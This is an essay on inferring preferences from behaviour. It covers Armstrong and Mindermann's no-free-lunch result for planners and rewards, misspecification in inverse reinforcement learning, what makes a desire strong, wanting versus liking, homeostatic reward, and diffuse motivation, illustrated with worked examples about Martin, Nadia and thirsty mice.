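The temptation explanation needs only a discount rate and two values, and it may well be the shortest program for Martin's policy. A list of everything he does would be much longer, but a degenerate pair doesn't need one. It can put the whole temptation program inside its planner, to calculate what Martin will do, and set his reward function to zero. It then makes the same predictions without implying that he wants anything.

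*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the paper's authors, contrasts this with physics, using an imagined theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. Nobody needs to choose between the two theories to make a prediction. The choice matters for preferences, because a machine built to satisfy them would act differently depending on which ones it inferred. A commenter on the post gives two examples. A machine might infer that a man who drinks coffee would rather not, but can't wake up without it. By similar reasoning, it might infer that people who have never tried heroin are making a mistake, since they would want it if they had.

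The third step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with evidence that people judge rationality differently, so any particular judgement adds information. The reversed pair doesn't depend on this conjecture, because adding two minus signs to a sensible pair is enough to produce it.

Both results depend on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the sensible pair is the single character "0" and every other pair is very long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which simple operations like flipping a sign or finding the largest number add at most c bits to a program. Ordinary programming languages seem to meet this condition with a fairly small c.

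Even a small c could matter, though, because under the usual simplicity prior each extra bit halves a theory's probability. If reversed pairs were always ten bits longer than sensible ones, the prior would favour the sensible ones by about 1,000 to 1. But there is no reason to expect reversed pairs to be consistently longer. "Take the largest" is as short as "take the smallest", and a program can store Martin's values with either sign. A language that reliably made the reversed pair longer would have to be designed by someone who already knew which pair was the sensible one.

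The argument from the degenerate pairs depends on whether the extra information in a sensible pair is large compared with c. In NIPS's 2018 reviews of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, one reviewer complained that the draft set no upper limit on a similar constant, so an enormous number of pairs could count as "among the simplest". The reviewer still expected the central claim to hold, and raised the paper's score after reading the authors' response. The reviewer also thought that the no-free-lunch theorem added little to Everitt's and that the result about simplicity was the real contribution.

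Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. If we count a program's running time as well as its length, the indifferent planner still scores as well as before, because it only has to run Martin's policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture in which Martin wants nothing on weekdays and is perfectly rational at weekends.

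### People agree about each other's mistakes

Most people would dismiss these pairs at once and largely agree about what Martin is doing. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, tested this with 120 people and a character much like him. Participants first saw two episodes suggesting that the character preferred a vegetarian café. One group then saw the character start along the shortest route to the café but go into a doughnut shop on the way. The other group saw the character take a longer route that avoided the shop. The first group rated explanations about giving in to temptation highest, and the second group favoured explanations about avoiding it. Both groups rated these above a wish for variety or a simple preference for doughnuts or long walks.

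Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people often agree in this way, and conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They hope that a few such assumptions, with enough data, would make it possible to infer the rest. This reply to the theorem therefore relies on more than behaviour and simplicity. Davidson's principle of charity and Lewis's principles for interpreting Karl are assumptions of the same kind.

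How far anyone can rely on the shared assumptions depends on where they come from. *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*, another post by one of the paper's authors, suggests that people have similar "empathy modules". The same module leads people to see motives in the weather and the stock market, so the author thinks it is a product of human evolution rather than of logic. Aliens with a different module might misread us no matter how much they knew.

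A commenter on the post disagreed, arguing that people can learn what "motivation" means from examples, just as they learn what "doorknob" means. The author replied that doorknobs exist in the world, whereas goals are interpretations we put on agents. The commenter answered that a new factory worker can learn what a colleague means by a machine "flooping" by noticing what the occasions have in common. On this view, aliens could learn "wants to take a walk" from labelled examples in the same way, and eventually the general idea of wanting.

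The commenter's proposal seems workable for ordinary cases, but it requires somebody to supply the labels. It also doesn't settle the edge cases, which people disagree about. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a 1974 study, people disagreed about which choice was rational in Allais's lotteries, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Two people who agree that Martin is tempted could easily disagree about whether he would be better off without doughnuts.

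### Evidence from inside the agent

Someone who could see how Martin reaches his decisions might not need to guess at his planner. An observer could start by asking him, but his answers are also behaviour, so they are already part of π, and the observer has to assume that he is honest and understands himself.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider looking inside the agent instead. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that only four tens could beat. Bob is unlikely to have them, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win money and think, given the odds, that her hand is better, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, given his confidence, that his is. These two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, and either makes her call rational given how she estimates his cards.

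If Alice were a program, we could read her code. One version of the code might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above 50%, while another might estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it is below 50%. In the first version, Alice clearly wants the money, provided that the variable labelled as her chance of winning really represents that chance. A brain has no such labels, so although internal evidence can narrow down the planner a great deal, the observer still has to assume what the internal states represent.

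### Estimating biases together with rewards

In practice, researchers choose a short list of planners and use the data to choose between them. Evans and colleagues wrote a program that considers agents with different rewards, beliefs, discount rates and amounts of randomness. Each agent chooses actions by the softmax rule and may discount hyperbolically. Agents can be "naive", expecting their future selves to weigh things as they do now, or "sophisticated", correctly predicting that they will give in to temptation. The program uses Bayes' rule to find the combinations of these properties that best explain the observed path.

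Suppose Martin is naive and k is 1, as before, and there is a second doughnut shop five steps from his office in the other direction. If he had wanted a doughnut when he set out, he would have gone there. A doughnut worth 6 at that distance has a discounted value of 6/(1 + 5) = 1. The café is eight steps away, so he sets out for it only if the meal is worth more than 1 × (1 + 8) = 9. He then stops at the first shop, two steps from the café, so the meal must be worth less than 6 × (1 + 2) = 18. His lapse gives the observer both a lower and an upper limit on how much he likes the café.

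If Martin is sophisticated, he may take a longer route to avoid the shop. But he might also take that route because he wants to eat at a noodle shop and doesn't know it is closed. The program keeps both explanations until other evidence distinguishes them.

In another example, a character eats at the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The program gives a 0.59 probability that the character prefers the café. That is not much above 0.5, but it rises if the program assumes beforehand that people seldom act at random. A version that doesn't allow for time inconsistency infers a preference for doughnuts, and has to treat the café visit as random.

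The program can reach these conclusions because its list of planners, which is its normative assumption, is short and contains no reversed ones. If Martin stops at the shop because a friend works there, and the program cannot represent that reason, it will attribute his behaviour to his tastes, his impatience or chance.

In 2018, Siddharth Reddy and colleagues modelled people as planning well but with mistaken beliefs about how the world works. They used tasks with known goals to estimate what people thought their actions would do. This method would suit Martin's case if he had misjudged the distance, but it would mislead an observer if he was giving in to temptation.

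Choosing a bias in advance is risky when nobody knows which bias the agent has. In 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues tried instead to learn the planner from data, using a neural network. They still had to start with either a set of tasks with known rewards or a planner that was close to rational. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues concluded that the approach faces significant practical difficulties.

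### Fixing the goal to find the beliefs

Economists usually assume that people's beliefs are correct, an assumption they call rational expectations. Suppose Martin thinks the café is six steps past the shop, when it is only two, and he stops at the shop. An observer who assumes his beliefs are correct will conclude that he likes the café meal at most 2 more than the doughnut, when he actually likes it 4 more. According to Rawat and Rust, even inverse reinforcement learning methods that never model the environment explicitly rely on this assumption.

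*Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) did the opposite, fixing the servers' goal and estimating their beliefs. It first estimated how likely each serve (to the receiver's left, right or body) really was to succeed in each situation, and calculated the best strategy.

The professionals fell well short of the best strategy. Rafael Nadal won 71% of his service games against Novak Djokovic, and the best strategy would have raised this to 91.5%. In tennis, winning slightly more points leads to winning many more games. A server who wins 55% of points instead of 50% wins 62.3% of games instead of 50%.

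The researchers then asked what servers must believe for their choices to make sense. They compared servers who plan for the whole game, for the current point, or only for the next serve. Among ten pairings of top players, planning for the point fitted best in four, planning for the serve in three, and planning for the game in one. In the other two, a purely statistical description fitted better than any of the three. The estimated beliefs made the three serve directions look more equal than they were. Anderson and colleagues conclude that servers lose games mainly because their beliefs are wrong, not because they cannot plan.

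Even when the goal is known, the beliefs we infer depend on how we assume the agent plans. Andy Murray won 72% of his service games against Djokovic. If he was planning for the whole game, his choices imply that he expected to win only 58%, but if he was planning one point at a time, they imply that his expectation was almost exactly right. The researchers reject the whole-game model partly because it implies that players are so pessimistic. This is reasonable, but it relies on an assumption about what sane players believe.

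A server might also vary his serves to stop opponents learning his habits, and the calculation for Nadal assumes that Djokovic wouldn't adapt. To address this, the researchers worked out strategies that are harder to predict, and these also raised win rates significantly. The assumption about the goal would be much harder to defend for Martin, because dinners, unlike tennis matches, aren't scored. Rawat and Rust note that there is still relatively little work on whether people choose badly because they can't optimise or because their beliefs are wrong.

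### How wrong can the behavioural model be?

No behavioural model will describe Martin perfectly, so it matters how much error an inference can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked this out for the three standard models, assuming unlimited data. Their weaker standard of success requires the inferred reward function to have the same best policies as the true one, and their stronger standard requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

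| Assumed model | Errors tolerated if only the best policies must be right | Errors tolerated if the whole ranking must be right |
|---|---|---|
| The agent always acts optimally | None | None, and it can fail even without errors |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, as long as the best actions are the most likely ones | A wrong β only |
| Maximum entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong weight on entropy only |

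Boltzmann rationality does well by the weaker standard. Suppose Martin prefers the café and goes there on 60% of evenings. The observer can infer his preference even if his lapses don't follow the softmax formula, because the café is still his most frequent choice. But if he gives in to the doughnut on two evenings out of three, the observer will wrongly infer that he prefers it. An observer using this model can therefore infer preferences correctly despite many kinds of random error, but not when a bias is strong enough to make the worse option the usual choice.

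None of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor, or wrong transition probabilities, except in trivial cases. Suppose Martin is Boltzmann-rational with a discount factor of 0.9. At the shop, the café meal is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 to him and the doughnut 6, so his choices favour the café by 2.1. An observer who wrongly assumes a discount factor of 0.5 looks for values that satisfy

0.25 × café − doughnut = 2.1

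A café meal worth −8 and a doughnut worth −4.1 would fit Martin's choices. He would then dislike both and walk on to delay the unpleasantness. At his real discount factor, that meal is worth −6.48 from the shop, which is worse than −4.1, so the observer would wrongly recommend the doughnut. With the correct discount factor, every pair of values that fits his choices favours the café.

Skalse and Abate found the result about discounting surprising, since researchers often choose the discount factor rather arbitrarily. The result is also a problem for assuming rational expectations, because an agent with false beliefs plans with different transition probabilities from the ones the observer assumes. But it is about getting the best policies exactly right. Skalse and Abate expect that a nearly correct discount factor would give nearly correct answers, though they didn't prove this. A 2021 study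 by Lawrence Chan and colleagues found that a wrong behavioural model can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves.

### Learning from several imperfect people

Researchers have recently tried to avoid describing the planner. Kim and colleagues' method needs only a limit on how far each person falls short, whatever the reason, so an observer could use it without deciding whether Martin is impatient or misinformed.

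Kim and colleagues prove that adding a person to the data always narrows the range of possible reward functions if that person does enough that nobody else has done and their limit is tight enough. The range can shrink to the right answer even when nobody in the data is close to optimal, provided that their different failings together rule out enough of the wrong reward functions. Kim and colleagues also construct cases in which maximum-entropy and ranking methods stay wrong by a fixed amount, while their own method gets arbitrarily close to the truth.

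The limits take the place of the normative assumptions. If the observer allows Martin a shortfall of 4, the true values of 10 and 6 remain possible. Every reward function on which he loves doughnuts and makes no mistakes also remains possible, because a limit on his errors doesn't imply that he makes any. Other people's choices could rule these functions out, but only if those people want the same things as Martin. It is fair to assume this of workers doing the same job, but not of people choosing their dinner.

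## Is the strength of a desire one stable number?

In the models of Martin's walk home, a doughnut is always worth 6 to him and a café meal is always worth 10. Only his beliefs and his distance from the food change. A real Martin would presumably want a second doughnut less than the first, and he might want neither if he had flu.

A belief-desire pair doesn't specify how strong the desire is, so utility models assign one number to each outcome, and most of them keep that number fixed.

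### Strength and motivational force

Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, separates the strength of a desire from how hard it pushes someone towards a particular action. He calls the push motivational force:

force = strength × (chance of satisfaction if she acts − chance if she doesn't)

Suppose Nadia is training as a nurse at evening classes. Her desire to qualify has a strength of 50, and her desire for a cigarette has a strength of 2. If she leaves the class for ten minutes, she is certain to get a cigarette, and if she stays, she can't have one, so the force towards leaving is 2 × 1 = 2. Staying would raise her chance of qualifying from 0.80 to 0.81, so the force towards staying is 50 × 0.01 = 0.5. She leaves, although she wants to qualify 25 times as much as she wants to smoke. If staying raised her chance by ten percentage points instead,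 the force towards staying would be 5, and she would stay.

The comparison gives the same answer as expected utility if her utility is the total strength of her satisfied desires. As with the umbrella, an observer who sees her leave can learn about how strong her desires are only if he knows what she thinks ten minutes of class are worth.

Sinhababu thinks a desire grows more intense when the person vividly imagines its object, so he doesn't treat its strength as completely fixed. He also allows someone to act on the weaker of two desires. An author may want to write a book partly for the satisfaction and even more for a kind of immortality, but also want not to act from vanity. If the desire to avoid vanity is strong enough, it can keep her from acting on the desire for immortality, and she writes for satisfaction alone, though an observer would see the same book either way.

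The blog post *Dimensions of Desire* (2008) argues that the common claim that everyone acts on their strongest desire is either trivial or false. If "strongest" means whichever desire wins, the claim is trivial, because we can't know which desire was strongest until the person acts. If it means the desire the person feels most, the claim is false, because people sometimes resist what tempts them most.

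But the claim has some content if strengths stay the same from one choice to the next. Suppose Nadia leaves class to smoke when ten more minutes of class would raise her chance of qualifying by one percentage point, but stays when they would raise it by five. Her desire to qualify must then be between 20 and 100 times as strong as her desire to smoke, so she should also stay when they would raise it by ten. If she leaves, her desires or beliefs have changed, or the theory is wrong. An observer who lets the strengths change freely can explain anything she does.

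### What makes a desire strong?

Nadia craves a cigarette many times a day, but she thinks smoking is bad for her and nearly always resists. She rarely feels anything about becoming a nurse, but she has gone to class three evenings a week for two years and turned down a better-paid job to do so. Which desire is stronger depends on whether strength means how often she feels a desire or how much it influences what she does.

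| What strength might be | Her craving | Her commitment |
|---|---|---|
| How intensely she feels it | Strong | Weak |
| How good she judges its object to be | Weak | Strong |
| How far it disposes her to act | Fairly weak | Strong |
| How far it draws her attention | Strong | Weak on most days |
| How long it lasts and how hard it is to undermine | Strong | Strong |
| How often it comes back | Strong | Weak |

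In *Dimensions of Desire Strength*, Burdman gives counterexamples to the first three accounts. Feeling is a poor guide to a desire's strength because it depends on beliefs. Smokers report stronger cravings when they expect to be able to smoke soon. A father may want to see his daughter again more than almost anything, but feel very little while he is confident that he will. If he thought he might never see her again, he would be desperate, though he would not love her any more.

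Judgements of goodness also fail as a measure of a desire's strength, because babies and animals have desires but probably make no such judgements, and a depressed man who thinks he deserves nothing good may strongly want bad things to happen to him. A subtler evaluative account measures strength by how well getting the desired thing reinforces behaviour, whatever the person thinks of it. Burdman accepts that this is one kind of strength, but sees no reason to treat it as the essential one.

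The motivational account is the closest to what utility models measure. It has trouble with desires that no action would serve, and it describes desires only while they are active. A pregnant woman who suddenly craves strawberries may want them very strongly, but only for an afternoon, while a student still wants to graduate when she is asleep. Burdman therefore adds persistence and recurrence to the list, and concludes that no item on it is the real measure of strength, since the one that matters depends on why we are asking.

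How often a desire recurs can matter a great deal for predicting behaviour. Suppose Nadia resists each craving to smoke with probability 0.99. Under a softmax model of a single occasion, she prefers not smoking by log(99) ≈ 4.6, a large gap. But if she has 20 independent cravings a day, her chance of getting through a 30-day month without smoking is 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. Burdman similarly argues that people with addictions can typically resist any one urge but struggle because the urges keep coming.

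The conference abstract *On Strength of Desires* rejects pluralism and defines strength as a desire's power to influence attention. One argument for this is that a belief or a physical obstacle can stop a strong desire from affecting action. The definition fits Nadia's craving well. Her commitment is harder to fit, because it organises her week without taking up much of her attention. A defender could reply that the commitment would take up all her attention if the college threatened to close the course.

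In people with addictions, too, reported craving for a substance is only weakly related to how far the substance biases their attention. *Multimodal Psychophysiological Assessment of Craving in Patients With Alcohol Dependence* cites a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.19 between the two. It also cites studies in which patients who reported little craving and strong motivation to abstain tended to avoid alcohol cues. So where someone looks can reflect a desire to avoid something as well as a desire for it.

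Pluralism seems right about the ordinary word "strong", but one number for motivational strength may be enough if we only want to predict the next choice. We can't infer from that number alone how much Nadia would enjoy the cigarette, whether she endorses wanting it, or how soon she will want another.

### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge use "wanting", in quotation marks, to mean a motivational pull that depends on the brain chemical dopamine and is often triggered by a cue, such as the smell of smoke. Liking is the pleasure of getting the thing. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews evidence that one can change without the other.

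Some of this evidence comes from rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain. They never chose to eat or drink, but when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths, they licked their lips as much as normal rats. In other experiments, stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more without making them like it more. People with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, gave normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes even when they were apathetic about getting them.

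In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a dose of cocaine too low to feel, or another for salt water. They insisted that both buttons were worthless and that they were pressing them about equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. An inverse reinforcement learning program would correctly assign that button a higher reward, but the reward would not correspond to pleasure or to any desire the users knew they had.

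Robinson and Berridge argue that repeated drug use makes some people's dopamine systems more sensitive for months or years, so that "wanting" grows while liking stays the same or falls. This fits a survey of 749 people, summarised in *Solving the Global Opioid Crisis*, in which wanting was higher in people with more severe problem use and liking was fairly stable.

*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* takes the more cautious view that wanting normally works by influencing how rewarding something is, and that the exceptions often involve artificial interference with the dopamine system, including in conditions such as addiction. That fairly describes the clearest cases, but there is some evidence of exceptions in ordinary life too. *“Wanting” versus “needing” related value* cites experiments in which cues for M&Ms led people to eat more of them even after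 they had eaten their fill.

*The Addict in Us all* concludes that everyone has at least two kinds of desire, one that responds to cues linked with past rewards and one that depends on what the person judges valuable on reflection. Nadia's craving and her commitment fit this division well. If the division is right, a single scale can still record which desire she acted on, but predicting her behaviour also requires knowing which cues she will meet.

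### A strong desire or a consistent chooser?

Suppose Leo chooses coffee over tea 88.1% of the time. If the inverse temperature β is 1, the value gap between the drinks is 2, since e² / (e² + 1) = 0.881. If β is 2, the gap is 1, so his preference is half as strong but he follows it more reliably. His choices depend only on the product of β and the gap, so observing more choices between coffee and tea cannot determine either one separately.

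An observer might try to tell the two descriptions apart by offering Leo £1 with the tea. If £1 is worth 1 to Leo under both descriptions, the first predicts that he will choose coffee 73.1% of the time, and the second predicts 50%. But if £1 is worth only 0.5 under the second description, both predict 73.1%. The test therefore works only if the observer already knows how much Leo values money on the same scale as the drinks.

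The same problem affects comparisons over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a parent who is less disposed to help his child when he is sleepy or in a low mood. It seems wrong to say that he cares less about her whenever he is tired. His desire may be just as strong but have less effect on what he does. A program that fixes β at 1 can't represent this, so it would infer that the desire itself had weakened.

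If β falls and everything else stays the same, all his choices should become more random, whereas if only his desire to help her weakens, his choice between coffee and tea should be unaffected. An observer who sees several kinds of choice, and assumes that β is the same for all of them, can use this difference to tell these changes apart.

### Thirst and other needs

Suppose water is worth 3 to a mouse while it is thirsty and 0 afterwards, and rest is always worth 1. If the mouse is thirsty for half the day, water is worth 1.5 on average. A model that uses this fixed value predicts that the mouse will drink all day, because 1.5 is more than 1, but the mouse drinks while it is thirsty and then rests.

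Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive the changing value of water from something that doesn't change. Their model gives each bodily quantity, such as water or temperature, an ideal level. "Drive" measures how far the body is from these levels, and the reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces drive:

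D = (Σ |ideal level − present level|ⁿ)^(1/m)

reward = D before − D after

The numbers n and m set how steeply drive rises. If n is 4 and m is 2, and only water is short, drive is the square of the shortage. A drink that supplies one unit then has these values:

| Shortage before the drink | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
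| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The reward from a drink depends on the animal's other needs as well. If the mouse is also three units short of food, the first drink reduces drive from √162 to √97, so the reward for that drink is about 2.9 instead of 5. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, if the animal discounts the future, maximising these rewards is the same as minimising the discounted total of its drive. In this model the animal has one stable aim, and the strength of its desire for water depends on the state of its body.

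An observer who could measure an animal's present needs would also need to know what it expects. In one experiment, researchers gave animals a cue and then an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the animals learned to counteract the drop. On the ninth day they got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. An observer who didn't know about the earlier injections would have seen the animals warm themselves for no apparent reason.

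A change in the body can also alter a desire before the animal learns anything new. In *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009) discuss how a cue that animals have learned to associate with an unpleasantly salty taste can become attractive the first time their bodies are short of salt, before they have tasted salt in that state. The model adjusts the cue's learned value, r, by a factor κ that represents the state of the body. Usually it multiplies the two, so that hunger makes a food cue more attractive and fullness makes it less so. But multiplying a negative value by a positive κ cannot make it positive, so for salt the model uses r + log κ. With r at −1.3 and κ at 10, the cue's value becomes −1.3 + 2.3 = 1.

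Bodily states and cues may also explain some of what looks like impatience. Hyperbolic discounting was one explanation for why Martin sets out for the café but stops for a doughnut, but the smell of the shop might instead make him want a doughnut more.

### Mice in a maze

Researchers have begun to infer changing rewards directly from behaviour. In 2022, Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, studied mice that had spent seven hours exploring a dark labyrinth with 127 junctions and end points. Ten of the mice were thirsty and could find water at one end point. The method describes the reward at place s and time t as a weighted sum of a few maps:

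r(s, t) = α₁(t) × u₁(s) + α₂(t) × u₂(s) + …

Every map u assigns each place a fixed reward, and the weights α drift gradually. A program estimates the maps and the weights together, without the water's location as input.

For the thirsty mice, two maps were enough. One had a high reward at the water and the other at the entrance, where the mice lived. The water was more rewarding at the start of a trip, but after about six seconds the entrance became more rewarding. The model predicted new trips much better than two methods that keep the reward fixed.

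Ashwood and colleagues attribute the change to the mice becoming less thirsty and more tired. Six seconds is rather quick for that, and the water port offers another explanation. It gave a drink at most once every 90 seconds, so a mouse that had just drunk from it had no reason to stay, however thirsty it was. A second group of ten mice showed no special interest in the same end point, but they had plenty to drink elsewhere and the end point had no water for them, so comparing the two groups doesn't isolate the effect of thirst either.

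Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, let the reward depend on where the mouse has just been. They also replace gradual drift with sudden switches between modes, as *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) had done. They analysed 238 recordings of 500 steps each, whereas Ashwood and colleagues had used about 200 short trips with similar shapes. They found a water mode, a home mode and an exploring mode. In the exploring mode, the reward was 0.7 for arriving at the water, 0.4 for staying there and 1.0 for leaving. Adding the previous location improved predictions for new recordings, which supports the idea that some of the apparent change in desire came from the port itself.

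Brain recordings offer a partial check on inferred rewards. Ke and colleagues also studied mice wandering in an empty arena, and found correlations of 0.04 to 0.48, across five modes, between the rewards they inferred and the animals' dopamine levels. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used data from the same experiment, but inferred a range of possible rewards for each action. It found a correlation of about 0.3 between average reward and average dopamine. These figures suggest that inferred rewards capture something real, but only roughly. If Robinson and Berridge are right about dopamine, what they capture is more likely to be "wanting" than pleasure.

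### Options that people can't rank

Even at a single moment, a person's desires may not fit on one scale. Suppose Nadia qualifies and gets two job offers. The hospital job is more exciting, and the clinic job is near her mother. After thinking hard, she doesn't prefer either. The hospital then offers £200 a year more. She would rather have the hospital job with the extra £200 than without it, but she still doesn't prefer it to the clinic job.

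Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. As with the rater who couldn't rank a blunt answer and a kinder one, equal utilities can't explain her lack of preference. If the two options had equal utility, the extra money would have made her prefer the hospital. No single utility function describes her preferences because they are incomplete, which means that for some pairs she neither prefers one option nor finds them equally good. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's completeness axiom rules this out.

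One reply is that Nadia does prefer one of the jobs but hasn't worked out which. That is surely true of some hard choices, but she might feel the same after learning everything she could about both jobs. Another reply is that £200 is too small for her to notice, but she always chooses the better-paid version of the same job.

Nadia has to take one of the jobs, and her choice won't show whether her preferences are incomplete. A larger set of choices might. Suppose people just like her split evenly between the hospital and the clinic, and still do after the hospital adds £200, but 98% of them take the extra £200 when the jobs are otherwise the same. In a softmax model with β = 1, the 98% implies that £200 is worth log(49) ≈ 3.9 units of utility. The model then predicts that 98% of them, rather than half, would choose the hospital with the extra £200 over the clinic.

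A defender of the single scale can say that people choose more consistently between similar options. If £200 is worth 0.05 on that scale, a β of 78 explains the 98%. With a β of 1 for the two different jobs, people should choose the better-paid hospital job 51.2% of the time, and it would take about 6,400 choices to distinguish that from an even split with reasonable confidence. But the observer can keep the single scale only by allowing a different β for each pair of options.

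Another approach is to give Nadia several utility functions and say that she prefers one option to another only if all of them rank it higher.

| | Hospital | Hospital + £200 | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility function that favours her career | 10 | 11 | 6 |
| Utility function that favours her family | 4 | 5 | 9 |

The extra £200 raises both numbers for the hospital, so she prefers the better-paid version. Neither version beats the clinic on both rows. This model fits her preferences exactly, but it represents the strength of her desire for the hospital job as a pair of numbers and doesn't predict which job she will take.

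### The price of a more flexible model

Fixed rewards can account for thirst if the state includes it. Drinking is then always worth 3 when the agent is thirsty and 0 when it isn't. Keramati and Gutkin's model does this in a principled way. An observer who can't see the relevant state can instead let the reward function change over time. Together, these methods can fit almost any change in behaviour, which makes it harder to tell which desire has changed.

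The thirsty mouse is a simple example. Both of these accounts fit its choices equally well:

| | Water, early | Rest, early | Water, later | Rest, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its thirst fades | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| It gets tired | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

In either case the gap goes from 2 in favour of water to 1 in favour of rest. With β = 1, the mouse drinks 88.1% of the time early on and 26.9% of the time later. Ashwood and colleagues point out that adding the same amount to the reward of every place at a given moment leaves the policy unchanged. So their result shows that water became less rewarding compared with other places, but the mice may still have wanted it just as much.

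The ambiguity grows with the number of time steps. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) uses a version of the result for fixed rewards in which the observer can choose a value for each state at each time step before the end. In the walk with five junctions and three turnings at each, 100 time steps give 1,500 unknown rewards but only 1,000 independent choice probabilities, so 500 numbers stay open instead of five.

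Shehab and colleagues narrow the choice by looking for the reward function that changes least often. Their program finds the longest stretch at the end of the record that a single reward function could explain, then repeats this on the remaining record until it reaches the start. They prove that this gives the fewest possible changes. This rule makes sense for an agent that finishes one job and starts another, but thirst probably fades gradually, so Ashwood and colleagues' assumption of slow drift may suit it better. Each assumption allows a reward function that fits past behaviour perfectly, so an observer has to choose between them on other grounds.

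Evidence about the agent's internal state can help. A researcher who suspects that thirst explains a mouse's behaviour can give the mouse a drink before it enters the maze, leave the water port working, and see whether it still heads for the water. In Nadia's case, it is much harder to know what to vary. An observer could say that £200 has one value when she compares two versions of the hospital job and another when she compares the hospital with the clinic. He would then have a utility function for every choice she has made, but no way to predict what she would do if a third job came up.

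## Can an agent be motivated without a definite goal?

Nadia's craving comes and goes, but it is always for a cigarette. Some motivation has no such object. On a wet Sunday, Tom opens the fridge, shuts it, looks out of the window, plays a few bars on his guitar and goes out without deciding where. If asked what he was after, he might truthfully say that he wasn't after anything.

Diffuse motivation shapes behaviour without representing any specific outcome to achieve. Besides restlessness like Tom's, it includes a low mood that dampens every pursuit, curiosity with no particular question in mind, and acting from a sense of who one is. An observer can easily name a desire that would explain any of these afterwards, but will find it harder to name one that predicts what the person will do next.

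### Restlessness and low mood

A neighbour who sees Tom at the fridge may infer that he is hungry. If so, he should eat when he finds something he likes, but he leaves last night's curry, which he loves. A desire for music or fresh air doesn't explain his behaviour either, because he drops each thing soon after getting it. A desire to stop feeling restless is a better explanation. If Tom has it, he should keep switching until something absorbs him, and he would welcome a phone call. But the neighbour still couldn't predict what he will try next, and Tom may not even have this desire, since people often pace or tap their feet with no thought of relief.

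Sinhababu imagines writing a paper while kicking the wall in time to music, and noticing the kicking only when an annoyed colleague thumps on the other side. He counts the writing as intentional and the kicking as unintentional, so his theory doesn't have to include a desire to kick. That seems right, but it leaves the kicking unexplained. An observer also has to decide which movements express a desire before inferring anything from them.

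When a low mood has weakened most of a person's desires, an observer can wrongly infer a strong desire for whatever the person still does. Suppose Priya would normally value dinner with a friend at 6, cooking a good meal at 4 and an evening on the sofa at 1. Going out and cooking each take effort, which reduces their value to her by 2. This week she stays on the sofa every night, and at least three explanations fit.

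| | Dinner with friend | Cooking | Sofa |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary week | 6 − 2 = 4 | 4 − 2 = 2 | 1 |
| She badly wants to rest | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Her mood cuts the value of everything by 70% | 1.8 − 2 = −0.2 | 1.2 − 2 = −0.8 | 0.3 |
| She thinks dinner or cooking has only a 30% chance of going well | 1.8 − 2 = −0.2 | 1.2 − 2 = −0.8 | 1 |

If Priya badly wants to rest and the friend turns up at her door, she will wish he had stayed away, even though seeing him now takes no effort (6 against 7). On the other two explanations, she will let him in. Those two can be separated by convincing her that dinner would go well. If pessimism was keeping her at home, she will go out, because dinner is worth 4 to her again. If her mood has cut the value of everything, she will still stay at home.

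A single number for her mood also lets an observer predict from the cancelled dinner that she will neglect her garden. Separate desires don't support that prediction, because a quarrel with the friend would explain the dinner without affecting the garden. The number has to reduce the value of each pursuit but not how much the effort counts against it. Reducing both would have the same effect as lowering β, so she would choose more randomly instead of settling on the sofa.

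### Curiosity and a sense of self

Meera is opening drawers in her late grandmother's attic. She isn't looking for any particular object, so no particular object would end her search. An observer might infer that she is looking for jewellery, but when she finds a ring in the third drawer, she admires it and opens the fourth.

Here the model can plausibly attribute to Meera a general desire to find out something new. If she has this desire, she should prefer drawers she hasn't opened, and go home when she has seen them all. Programmers give exploring machines a similar motive by making the reward shrink with familiarity. For example, a drawer might give a reward of 1/√n the nth time the machine opens it, so the first three rewards are 1, 0.71 and 0.58. An observer who assumes that each drawer has a fixed reward will conclude that Meera likes drawers, and will expect her to open the same ones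 tomorrow.

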